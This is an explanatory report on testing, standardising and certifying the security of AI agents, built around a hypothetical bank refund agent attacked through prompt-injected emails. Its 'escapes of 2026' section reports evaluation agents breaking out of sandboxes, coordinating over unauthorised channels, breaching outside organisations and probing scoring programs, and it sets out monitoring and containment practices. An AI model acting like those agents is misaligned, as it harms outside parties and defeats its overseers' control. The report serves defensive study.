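Testing through the public interface is cheap and shows what an ordinary attacker would face. But if 300 hostile emails fail, the laboratory cannot tell whether the model ignored them or a filter deleted them first. If the filter deleted them, a fraudster who finds a way round it will reach a model that nobody has tested. The laboratory therefore also needs access with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI gave UK AISI in 2025.

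Having the full weights also makes a test easier to repeat, because the laboratory can keep an exact copy of the model. Singh and colleagues warn that services reached over the internet can change between tests. If the bank builds its agent on a model whose weights anyone can download, attackers can have the weights too, and the laboratory should test for attacks that use them.

Models with reduced safeguards need stronger containment, since they may do things that the released version would refuse to do.

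### Computing power and the protection of weights

The bank needed about 5,800 trials without a successful attack to put a persistent fraudster's estimated chance of success at no more than 5%. If each trial takes two minutes (an invented figure), the test takes 193 hours in one simulated bank, or about four hours in fifty running in parallel. Each simulated bank needs its own mailbox and payment records, because a refund in one trial could otherwise affect another. Automated searches need more attempts, and an algorithm that makes 256,000 queries to find one attack would take about three days at one query a second.

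If the laboratory uses the model over the internet, the developer's computers can do most of this work, but if it has the full weights, it has to run the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fill the memory of 25 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. The largest models in TrojAI have 9 billion parameters and take up 18 gigabytes, so they fit on one such chip. A university laboratory could therefore examine small models thoroughly but might be unable to load the largest.

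As Singh and colleagues point out, more computing power does not help if the scenarios come from a narrow set of ideas.

A laboratory that holds a valuable model's weights becomes a target for thieves. It can keep the weights on machines with no internet connection, give few people access and log every attempt to copy them. Alternatively, its staff can test the model on the developer's premises, so that the weights stay there. But the developer could then watch the testers' attacks, and the laboratory would have to rely on computers that the developer controls. A certifier would need to know which arrangement the laboratory used.

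### A simulated bank and a simulated internet

The refund agent needs a mail server, a customer database, payment software and a login system around it. Security engineers already build similar environments, called cyber ranges, to practise attacking and defending ordinary networks. On a range, testers can set the attacker's starting access, watch how the defences respond and replay a break-in.

According to Singh and colleagues, environments built for AI agents often leave out the legal, identity and privacy consequences of an action. Such differences from the real system can make an agent look more or less safe than it is. Suppose a bank's real payment software pays only the account that made the purchase, but the simulated software accepts any account number. The test would count frauds that the real bank would have blocked. If the simulation instead included a check that the real bank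 lacks, the agent would look too safe.

The agent may also need the internet, for example to look up a parcel on a courier's website. The laboratory can copy the necessary pages into the simulation or allow connections to a few real addresses. Copied pages are safer and stay the same between tests, but the agent may notice that some are missing and realise it is in a test. Real addresses are more convincing, but the agent could use any permitted connection to get out of the simulation.

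### Test software

NIST released Dioptra, a free testing platform, in July 2024 to help developers and users measure how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. NIST (2026) still listed Dioptra among its projects in January 2026.

DARPA supported two other free tools through GARD, a research programme that ended in 2024 and worked on defending machine learning against deception. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences, and Armory runs such attacks on a model in a repeatable way. Both grew out of work on systems that classify images, sound and similar data, so they would suit the bank's cheque reader better than its refund agent.

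UK AISI's Inspect, which the institute released in 2024 and has continued to develop, is better suited to agents. A tester supplies the tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect can run the agent's commands in a container, a walled-off part of a computer, and it logs each step. The tester still has to build the bank, and the container isolates the agent only if the host computer is configured properly.

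Testing tools need maintenance because models and the ways of connecting to them change quickly. Singh and colleagues advise checking a tool's current state instead of relying on the paper that introduced it, since developers abandon projects. A certification scheme would also have to record which version of a tool each laboratory used, or a software update could look like a change in the agent's security.

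### Records, staff and findings

Singh and colleagues list six kinds of record that a reviewer needs to check a result. For the refund agent, these would be:

- the scenarios, including every email and customer account;
- the platform, meaning the versions and settings of the model and all other software;
- the execution, meaning what the agent read, did and wrote, and any intervention by staff;
- the correct answers, such as which refunds the bank's rules allow;
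- the attacks, linked to the runs in which testers used them;
- the approvals and decisions that set the scope of the test.

Without the platform record, evaluators could mistake the effect of a change in the mail software for an improvement in the agent. They also need the attack record to tell whether the attacks were any good.

The staff need skills in both machine learning and conventional security. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, drew on both. The facility also needs engineers to build and maintain the simulation, and someone with the authority to stop a test.

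Before testing starts, the laboratory should agree on who may see a successful attack, how soon the developer receives it and when the laboratory may publish it. Since attacks that beat a strong model often work on others, the laboratory may have to warn several developers. In comments to NIST, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like those for ordinary software, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

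### Eleven requirements for a shared sandbox

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027. In a sandbox, a company works on an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it, and the authority issues an exit report. Participation is voluntary and does not replace conformity assessment. Some sandboxes will include technical tests, and Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, set out 11 requirements for the infrastructure. They based these on the Act, consultations with authorities and their own work as testers in a pilot.

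| Requirement | What the infrastructure must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Customisation | Let the parties choose tests and thresholds for each system |
| 2. Outside tools | Run tools from different suppliers and put their results into one form |
| 3. Tailored dashboards | Show officials, testers, lawyers and managers the results they each need |
| 4. Open-source core | Let outsiders inspect the sandbox's own code |
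| 5. Plug-ins | Let others add tests for their sector without changing the core |
| 6. Portability | Run entirely on the company's premises if necessary, with identical outputs |
| 7. Access by role | Limit each party to the information its role requires |
| 8. Automatic reports | Produce reports for different readers from the same evidence |
| 9. Audit trail | Reveal whether anyone altered the results |
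| 10. Shared data format | Store all results in a common form that computers can compare |
| 11. Cybersecurity | Protect the system, the test data and the evidence from intruders |

The sixth requirement would let the bank keep its customers' emails on its own computers during a test. The bank would then be holding the evidence about its own agent, so the ninth requirement would matter to the authority.

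Buscemi and colleagues found no existing tool that met all 11 requirements. AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit, was the closest in purpose. It combines automated tests with checks on how an organisation manages AI, but has no documented way to bring in results from arbitrary outside tools. COMPL-AI, which turns the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks, works only with language models and its own tests.

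Their own Configurator is free, open-source software intended to fill this gap. They graded it themselves, and their pilot only partly tested three of the requirements (outside tools, dashboards and reports), though it contributed to an official exit report. They acknowledge that the audit trail, storage and cybersecurity depend heavily on whoever hosts the software.

The 11 requirements mostly concern how several parties collect and share evidence. A sandbox could meet all of them and still test systems with weak attacks. The cybersecurity requirement is about keeping intruders out, and none of the requirements specifically covers containing the agent being tested.

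### How much a test result can support

Singh and colleagues propose 15 measures for judging a sandbox. Five are basic: realistic surroundings, control over scenarios, observability, containment and reproducibility. Seven cover timing, networks, physical machinery, the use of real software or hardware, attacks and faults, moving scenarios between tools, and evidence that results hold outside the sandbox. The last three are scale, openness to audit and records of how people made decisions. Some of these measures apply mainly to robots and industrial equipment, so the refund agent would not need all of them.

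An assessor grades each measure as strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear, always in relation to a particular claim. The overall grade is the lowest among the measures that the claim needs:

L(D) = min e(d), for every measure d that claim D depends on.

Here e(d) is the grade for one measure, and "unclear" counts as "absent". Suppose the bank claims that its agent will resist hostile emails in live service, and an assessor gives these invented grades:

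| Measure | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Experts who knew the defences wrote them | Strong |
| Observability | The laboratory logged every email, action and payment | Strong |
| Reproducibility | The laboratory kept the model, settings and scripts | Strong |
| Realism | The emails resemble the bank's, but the customers never reply | Moderate |
| Results outside the sandbox | The bank has made only a brief, informal comparison with live mail | Weak |

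The evidence for the claim is weak overall. Another month of attacks in the same sandbox would not change this, but a careful pilot on live mail could raise the grade to moderate. The bank could also claim only that the agent resisted these attacks in this simulation. The grade for that claim could be higher because it does not depend on results outside the sandbox.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to agents tested in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two simulated environments. Under the rule, a buyer cannot conclude from good scores there that an agent is safe to use with real accounts. The logs and repeatability are strong, but there is no evidence about containing the agent's actions in real accounts.

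This rule sensibly guards against overclaiming, but it relies on the assessor's judgement. An assessor who wants a better result could argue that the weakest measure is irrelevant. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a measure because its grade is inconvenient, but a certifier would have to enforce that ban. Even a "strong" grade also doesn't give the probability that an attack will fail.

### The escapes of 2026

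Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber capability evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

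Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's case began with a misunderstanding. Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the live internet while telling the models they were in an offline simulation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the models had broken into three real organisations in tests going back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model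 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google and Meta also disclosed escapes. He links to news reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that a sandbox error led to a Meta model breaching an outside firm.

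Nobody knows how many escapes there were. The TechRadar article counts about 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions at the four companies from July to October, about half of which affected outsiders. Its author thinks the true number is above 80. Johnson reports that many of the developers' researchers thought hundreds or thousands were possible. Detection and notification were often slow. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May, and OpenAI told Australia about another after 84 days.

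The Anthropic case shows why a facility should not rely on instructions to contain a model. Telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect it, and if the model believes the claim, it may have less reason to hold back. Before each run, staff should test the boundary by trying to connect to outside systems from the machine the agent will use. They should do this for the refund agent too, because the bank may have built it on a model that is also good at breaking into computers.

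### The US practices for preventing and handling escapes

Three US agencies responded on 16 October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices in five phases. It is the work of CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, an executive order tells US agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI.

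The practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. Actions caused by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor count as instructed, because an attacker directed them. If a fraudster's email makes the refund agent attack another company, the agencies would not treat the attack as primarily a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident. TechRadar's contributor regards this exclusion as a blind spot. A security laboratory should apply the same containment whether or not an attacker directed the action, since it sends agents hostile instructions on purpose.

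When preparing a run, operators should give agents only the access their tasks require, discard infrastructure after one use, and restrict communication between agents. Network connections should go through a monitored gateway and, if possible, reach only a short list of permitted addresses. The agencies single out channels through which an agent could copy its own weights or run a model unobserved. They advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. People and AI systems should test the controls by attacking them before use, but AI systems should do this only where they could not harm critical systems if they strayed from the task. Operators should also hold drills, bring in outside auditors, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk.

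According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers, operators should monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. They should also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. Agents must not be able to alter the logs, and testers should attack the monitors too, because a model's output may contain an attack on the program that reads it. According to Johnson, METR's president told Congress that developers relied almost entirely on AI for monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. TechRadar's contributor would also monitor the login credentials and access tokens that agents use, because the services that receive them keep records an agent cannot easily rewrite.

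To respond to an incident, the operator should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, cancel any credentials they obtained and rebuild compromised environments. It should preserve the model, the test environment and the logs, including actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Participants in a NIST workshop in May said that isolating one computer may not be enough, because an agent can have access to several other services. They also said that an incident may be hard to reproduce, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, adds that an organisation that cannot see how far an incident has spread may have to shut down far more than necessary.

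Before restarting after an incident, the operator should rebuild from verified copies, fix the weaknesses the agent used and check that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown switches work. One suggested check is to replay the recorded incident and see whether the new controls would have caught it. This tests the controls well against that sequence of actions, but the same agent might act differently in a new run. After an incident in training, the operator should avoid retraining that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect.

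The operator should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. It must also make any reports the law requires. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies also ask for voluntary reports of incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and for public disclosure as early as feasible, where appropriate.

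These recommendations address the summer's failures. Restricting communication between agents would have made the July attack harder to coordinate, and a tested gateway might have revealed Anthropic's open connection. But the practices are voluntary. The agencies also deferred a common severity scale to future work, so two laboratories may classify the same escape differently. The lawyers writing in National Law Review still expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

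NIST also plans to update its general guidance on responding to computer security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The bank could need both, because its agent might pay a forbidden refund with or without an attack.

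## Which standards can an AI system be tested against?

Several bodies have published AI security standards, but none of the main standards sets a maximum success rate for attacks. A laboratory can measure how often hostile emails fool a bank's AI refund agent, but someone else has to decide what rate is acceptable.

In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI adopted EN 304 223, the nearest thing to a security standard for AI products. It sets out what developers and operators should do, but not how an assessor should test whether they have done it well. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have drafted a cybersecurity standard to support the EU's AI Act. Most of the other documents are rules for managing an organisation, general guidance or lists of known attacks.

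### Four conditions for a testable requirement

Phone makers often advertise the water-resistance rating IPX7. To earn it, a phone has to spend 30 minutes under a metre of water without letting in a harmful amount. This requirement is testable because it has a defined object (the phone), a procedure and a pass threshold, and because laboratories that test identical phones will nearly always get the same result.

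All four conditions are hard to meet in AI security. The object being tested could be the language model, the refund agent or the bank's procedures, and CEN and CENELEC (2024) devoted part of a report on AI conformity assessment to defining the possible objects. The test procedure has to account for attackers who adapt, and the acceptable threshold depends on what the agent can do.

Agreement between testers is hard to achieve even when the other three conditions hold. Suppose a standard lets the agent pass if no more than 3 of 300 hostile emails succeed, and two laboratories draw their emails at random from the same large pool. If the agent's true attack success rate is p and the trials are independent, its chance of passing is

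P = Σ C(300, k) pᵏ(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3,

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k emails out of 300. The chance that one laboratory passes the agent and the other fails it is 2P(1 − P).

| True success rate | Chance of passing | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% | 12% |
| 1% | 65% | 46% |
| 2% | 15% | 25% |

An agent with a true rate of 1% would get conflicting verdicts almost half the time, and one with a rate of 2% would still pass about one time in seven. With 3,000 emails and a limit of 30, the 2% agent would almost never pass, but the 1% agent would still pass only about half the time. A standard therefore has to set the number of trials as well as the limit.

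Real laboratories would disagree more often than this, because their attackers differ in skill. Before publishing a test method, a standards body could have several laboratories test copies of the same agent and measure how much their results differ.

### ETSI EN 304 223

The standard is based on the UK government's voluntary code of practice, which ETSI turned into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a full European standard. Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, reports that the standard also draws on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies, and that the British government planned to update its code to match. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the approval process gathered comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw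 any conflicting national standards.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers all kinds of AI models and systems, including generative AI. It is not meant for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them. It defines five roles: developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and "affected entities", meaning people and technologies that AI systems affect indirectly. An organisation can have several roles. For example, a bank that builds and runs an AI agent and controls the customer records is a developer, a system operator and a data custodian. The company that trained the agent's language model is also a developer.

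The requirements follow the life of an AI system through five stages and 13 principles:

| Stage | Principles | What one provision means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4: awareness of threats, secure design, risk management, human responsibility | The agent has only the permissions it needs |
| Development | 5–9: protection of assets, infrastructure and supply chain, documentation, testing | The bank tests the agent before putting it into service |
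| Deployment | 10: communication with users | The bank tells users about the agent's limits and likely failures |
| Maintenance | 11–12: updates and monitoring | The bank logs what the agent and its users do |
| End of life | 13: disposal | The bank securely deletes the data and settings |

The principles are divided into 72 numbered provisions. About two-thirds use "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard. The rest use only "should", which marks a recommendation, so an organisation can ignore them and still conform. Of the six provisions on testing, only two are requirements.

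Some provisions are easy to check. Developers must release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of files, for any model components they make available to others. An assessor can calculate the hash of the file the bank received and compare it with the one the developer released. Developers and operators must also publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, which an assessor can look up. Others need more judgement, such as the requirement for "proportionate" protection of confidential model weights.

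Most of the provisions concern what organisations do, such as training staff, keeping inventories and documenting decisions. An assessor could therefore spend most of an assessment interviewing the bank's staff and reading its records without attacking the agent.

### What an assessor would still have to decide

One of the two testing requirements is that developers ensure that everything they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process". Suppose the bank gives an assessor a report showing that its staff sent the refund agent 300 emails from a published set of attacks, and 9 of them produced a forbidden refund. The standard does not say whether this is a pass. A lenient assessor and a strict one could both defend their decisions:

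| Question | Lenient assessor | Strict assessor |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bank have to test? | The agent as it was on the day of the test | The agent with its present model, instructions and tools |
| Which attacks count as a test? | Any recognised set | New attacks by people who know the agent's defences |
| How many attempts are enough? | 300 | Enough to estimate the risk from a persistent fraudster |
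| Does the 3% success rate matter? | No, because the provision only requires testing | Yes, because a test that changes nothing is no use as an assessment |

Even a strict assessor could not insist on outside testers, because the ETSI standard only recommends them. She would also struggle to insist on new tests after an update. Operators must re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, but the standard only recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs fresh tests, and it doesn't define "major".

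The assessor could use the provision, carried over from the British code, that systems must "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines an adversarial attack broadly enough to include prompt injection, although it names prompt injection only in the introduction. Under a literal reading, the agent would fail after one successful email attack. But ETSI acknowledges that some risk will remain whatever controls an organisation applies, so the assessor has to decide how many successful attacks are too many. The EUCC ranks attackers by strength to help with such decisions, but EN 304 223 has no equivalent.

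In January 2026, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, a companion document on how to assess conformity with the standard, according to Wired-Gov. It could settle many of these questions. An implementation guide, TR 104 128, already exists, and its worked examples include a company's customer service chatbot, according to ETSI. Such examples can help the bank's engineers, but an assessor cannot fail the bank for departing from them.

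ETSI also describes EN 304 223 as positioned to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. As of December 2026 this had no legal effect, because the EU had not recognised EN 304 223 as a standard for the Act. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), therefore does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation.

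### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a bank's credit-scoring system would, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

Robustness concerns errors and faults that occur without an attacker, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate interference. A loan system lacks robustness if it approves a very large loan because an applicant typed his income into the wrong box. If the applicant instead makes meaningless changes to the form because he has worked out that they raise his score, he is attacking the system.

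The Act requires AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The word "appropriate" allows the same article to cover both a credit-scoring system and a medical device. However, the Act does not say how to test these measures or how well they must work, so a laboratory cannot test a system against the article alone.

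The EU fills in such details through harmonised standards. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard for part of a law. Experts draft it, including an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

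From then on, the law presumes that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in other ways, but it must then show that its approach is good enough. An authority can still challenge a system that follows the standard, though the presumption puts the authority at a disadvantage. If the standard contains a weak test, providers can gain this legal protection for weak systems.

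### A late and unfinished cybersecurity standard

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The JRC, the Commission's research service, had reported in 2024 that drafting was slower than expected and that experts often struggled to agree even on the scope of new standards.

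The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, and law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity applies to Article 17 of the Act. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption that its system meets the security requirements of Article 15.

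The standard for that purpose is the draft prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC sent it to national bodies for comment on 7 May 2026 and listed it for publication on 12 January 2027. The text of the draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves servers and networks to other standards. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control most types of attack. Its definition of prompt injection includes both instructions an attacker writes directly to the system and instructions hidden in a document. However, the part on threats specific to generative AI is about a page long, while the part on data poisoning is more than two pages.

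The draft goes further than EN 304 223 on testing. A clause of about three pages covers when in a system's life to test, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, resistance to poisoning, red teaming, and acceptance criteria. The draft is also supposed to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but the part on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, too short to set separate limits for every kind of attack and every use from credit scoring to medical devices. Providers will probably still have to choose many of the limits themselves.

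The introduction to the draft gives providers further room. Because methods for securing AI are not equally mature for every type of system, a provider may use alternative measures if a technique is "not reasonably attainable" and the provider justifies its choice in writing. This is sensible for new technology, since otherwise a provider might have to use a defence that does not work on its system. But two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a justification is good enough.

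The Act's duties for high-risk systems will begin even if the standard is not ready. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the late standards were one reason for the delay, but the new dates are fixed. The rules generally apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

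EN 18286 took about a year from the start of consultation to its recognition in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be ready around May 2027, leaving providers of credit-scoring systems about seven months to apply it.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity.

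### Management standards and guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for dealing with AI. An auditor could ask the bank who approved the refund agent, how the bank assessed its risks and what happened after the last incident. The auditor can find that the bank has failed to meet the requirements, but they apply to the bank's management, not to the agent. CEN and CENELEC's draft mentions an AI management system only in an annex of recommended organisational controls.

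ISO/IEC 27090 is more relevant because it covers security threats to AI systems. It is guidance, so it can help the bank choose its defences, but it contains no requirements that the agent could be tested against. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC used its definition of data poisoning in their own draft.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is also guidance and does not contain a laboratory test for an AI system. It explains how the results that NIST's general cyber security framework recommends apply to AI. These results include knowing what systems an organisation has and detecting attacks on them. An organisation can use the profile to compare its current practice with its goals.

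NIST's planned control overlays would come closer to testable requirements. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for US federal computer systems, with procedures for checking each one. An overlay is a set of these controls, selected and adapted for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents working together. An assessor could check whether the refund agent has a specified control, but would still need to attack the agent to find out how well the control works.

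### Lists of attacks

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems that includes real cases and possible defences. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes lists of the ten most important risks for particular kinds of software. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first, and OWASP has a separate list for agents.

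A laboratory can use these catalogues to check whether it has missed a whole class of attack. For example, a team that has spent a month writing hostile emails might notice that it has never tested whether somebody could tamper with the bank's refund policy, which the agent reads before each decision.

Neither MITRE nor OWASP specifies in these lists how many attacks to try or how many may succeed. A vendor could truthfully claim to have tested its agent against all ten OWASP risks after trying one weak attack for each. ETSI lists ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange, a larger guide to AI security, as useful references, but conformity with EN 304 223 does not require them. ETSI's TR 103 910, a report on test methods for machine learning, describes types of test and quality criteria.

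### Whether to set thresholds now

Standards bodies have to decide whether to put numerical limits into standards while test methods are still changing. The approaching legal deadlines are a good argument for including them. If no standard has a limit by December 2027, each provider of a high-risk system will choose its own, and authorities will have no common basis for rejecting one that is too lenient. Buyers already lack a common basis for rejecting weak systems. The models in the 2026 red-teaming competition differed so widely that even a crude limit would have excluded the weakest.

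However, a limit on how often attacks may succeed is only as good as the attacks used in the test. If a standard in 2024 had allowed a 15% success rate for the existing AgentDojo attacks, the agent that CAISI tested would have passed, because those attacks worked 11% of the time, although better attacks worked 81% of the time. If the standard had been harmonised, the provider would also have gained a legal presumption that the agent was secure. Developers would also have had a reason to train their systems on the standard's attacks.

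Standards bodies are slow to correct such mistakes. The Commission waited almost three and a half years from its first request until one AI Act standard was ready. To speed up the remaining work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation went well, and to leave comments for the next edition. If a national body found a serious fault in the acceptance criteria but too few others joined it in rejecting the draft, the standard might therefore be published with the fault. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how these organisations work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

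A good compromise would be to standardise the parts of a test that are already well understood. A standard could require every laboratory to report the number of trials, the attacker's knowledge and access, the grader's error rates and the agent's success at its normal work. It could also set firm limits that ordinary software enforces, such as the largest refund the agent can pay without approval. These requirements would remain useful even if someone invented a new kind of prompt injection.

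The limit on successful attacks could go in a separate document, along with the attacks themselves, that a regulator or scheme owner revises every few months. NIST's catalogue already takes a somewhat similar approach. Its control on failed logins requires a maximum number of consecutive attempts but lets each organisation choose the number. For the refund agent, it would be better for the banking regulator to set the limit than the bank, which has an interest in choosing one it can easily meet.

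Monitoring after certification could show when a limit is out of date. A single audit is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing, so TS 104 008, a specification that ETSI (2026) announced in January, sets out a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment. According to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, the method turns legal requirements into measurable criteria that computers can check. For the refund agent, computers could check every payment against the bank's rules. They would miss frauds that look like ordinary refunds, so the bank would still need people to test the agent by attacking it.

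### The standards side by side

The table includes the AI Act's own requirement for comparison.

| Document | Object | Latest status by December 2026 | Test method | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Left to standards | An "appropriate" level |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI systems and the organisations that build and run them | Published December 2025 | Requires testing without specifying a method | No numerical limit |
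| ETSI TS 104 216 | Conformity with EN 304 223 | In development in January 2026 | Its intended subject | Not yet known |
| prEN 18282 | High-risk AI systems, AI-specific weaknesses only | Draft, listed for publication in January 2027 | A clause on several kinds of security test | A short part on acceptance criteria |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | In effect since October 2026 | Audit of the organisation | No limit on successful attacks |
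| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Published 2023 | Audit of the organisation | No limit on successful attacks |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats to AI systems | Draft in May 2026 | Guidance only | None |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | An organisation's cyber security | Preliminary draft, with comments due by January 2026 | Comparison of present practice with goals | None |
| NIST control overlays | Controls on particular kinds of AI system | Proposed August 2025 | Checks on each control | Some values left to the organisation |
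| MITRE ATLAS | Attack methods | Published catalogue | None | None |
| OWASP top ten lists | Common risks | Published catalogues | None | None |

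## Who is qualified to test and certify, and what keeps them independent?

A bank that wants to test its AI refund agent by having it attacked can choose among dozens of security companies, but it has little way of knowing which are good at this. For other kinds of testing, such as of drinking water or electrical goods, buyers can look for an accredited laboratory. Accreditation for firms that test AI systems began only in 2026, and nobody has yet shown that two accredited firms would reach the same verdict on the same agent.

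Even a skilled tester may be too lenient, because the company that sells an AI system usually chooses and pays the tester, who may want to be hired again. In an Indian experiment, environmental auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audited often filed false reports. Their reports became much more accurate when someone else chose and paid them.

### Standards for laboratories, certifiers and accreditors

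Three international standards set the usual rules for competence and independence:

| Standard | Applies to | Some of its requirements | What this would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Competent staff, suitable methods, known measurement uncertainty | The laboratory can show that its method works and state the margin of error in its attack success rate |
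| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A decision by people who did not carry out the evaluation, and no consultancy on the product | The certifier has not helped the bank to design the agent's defences |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Assessors who know the field, and no sale of the services that the accreditor assesses | The accreditor can send somebody who recognises a feeble prompt injection |

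The standards are general, so an accreditor has to work out what competence means in each field. This is fairly simple for a laboratory that weighs things, because an assessor can give it an object of known mass. It is harder for a laboratory that tests the security of AI agents. The assessor has no agent with a known resistance to attack, since a better attacker might always find a new weakness.

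UKAS, the British accreditor, has already accredited the standards and certification company BSI to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. UKAS assessed BSI under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems. The bank can therefore get an accredited opinion on its AI procedures, but BSI's accreditation is not evidence that BSI could break into the agent.

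### A proficiency test for AI attackers

Accreditors assess a laboratory through paperwork, interviews and comparisons of its results with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to make these comparisons where possible. They often do so through a proficiency test, in which an organiser sends the same item to several laboratories and compares their answers.

The organiser usually converts each answer into a score:

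z = (x − X)/σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value, and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction is not.

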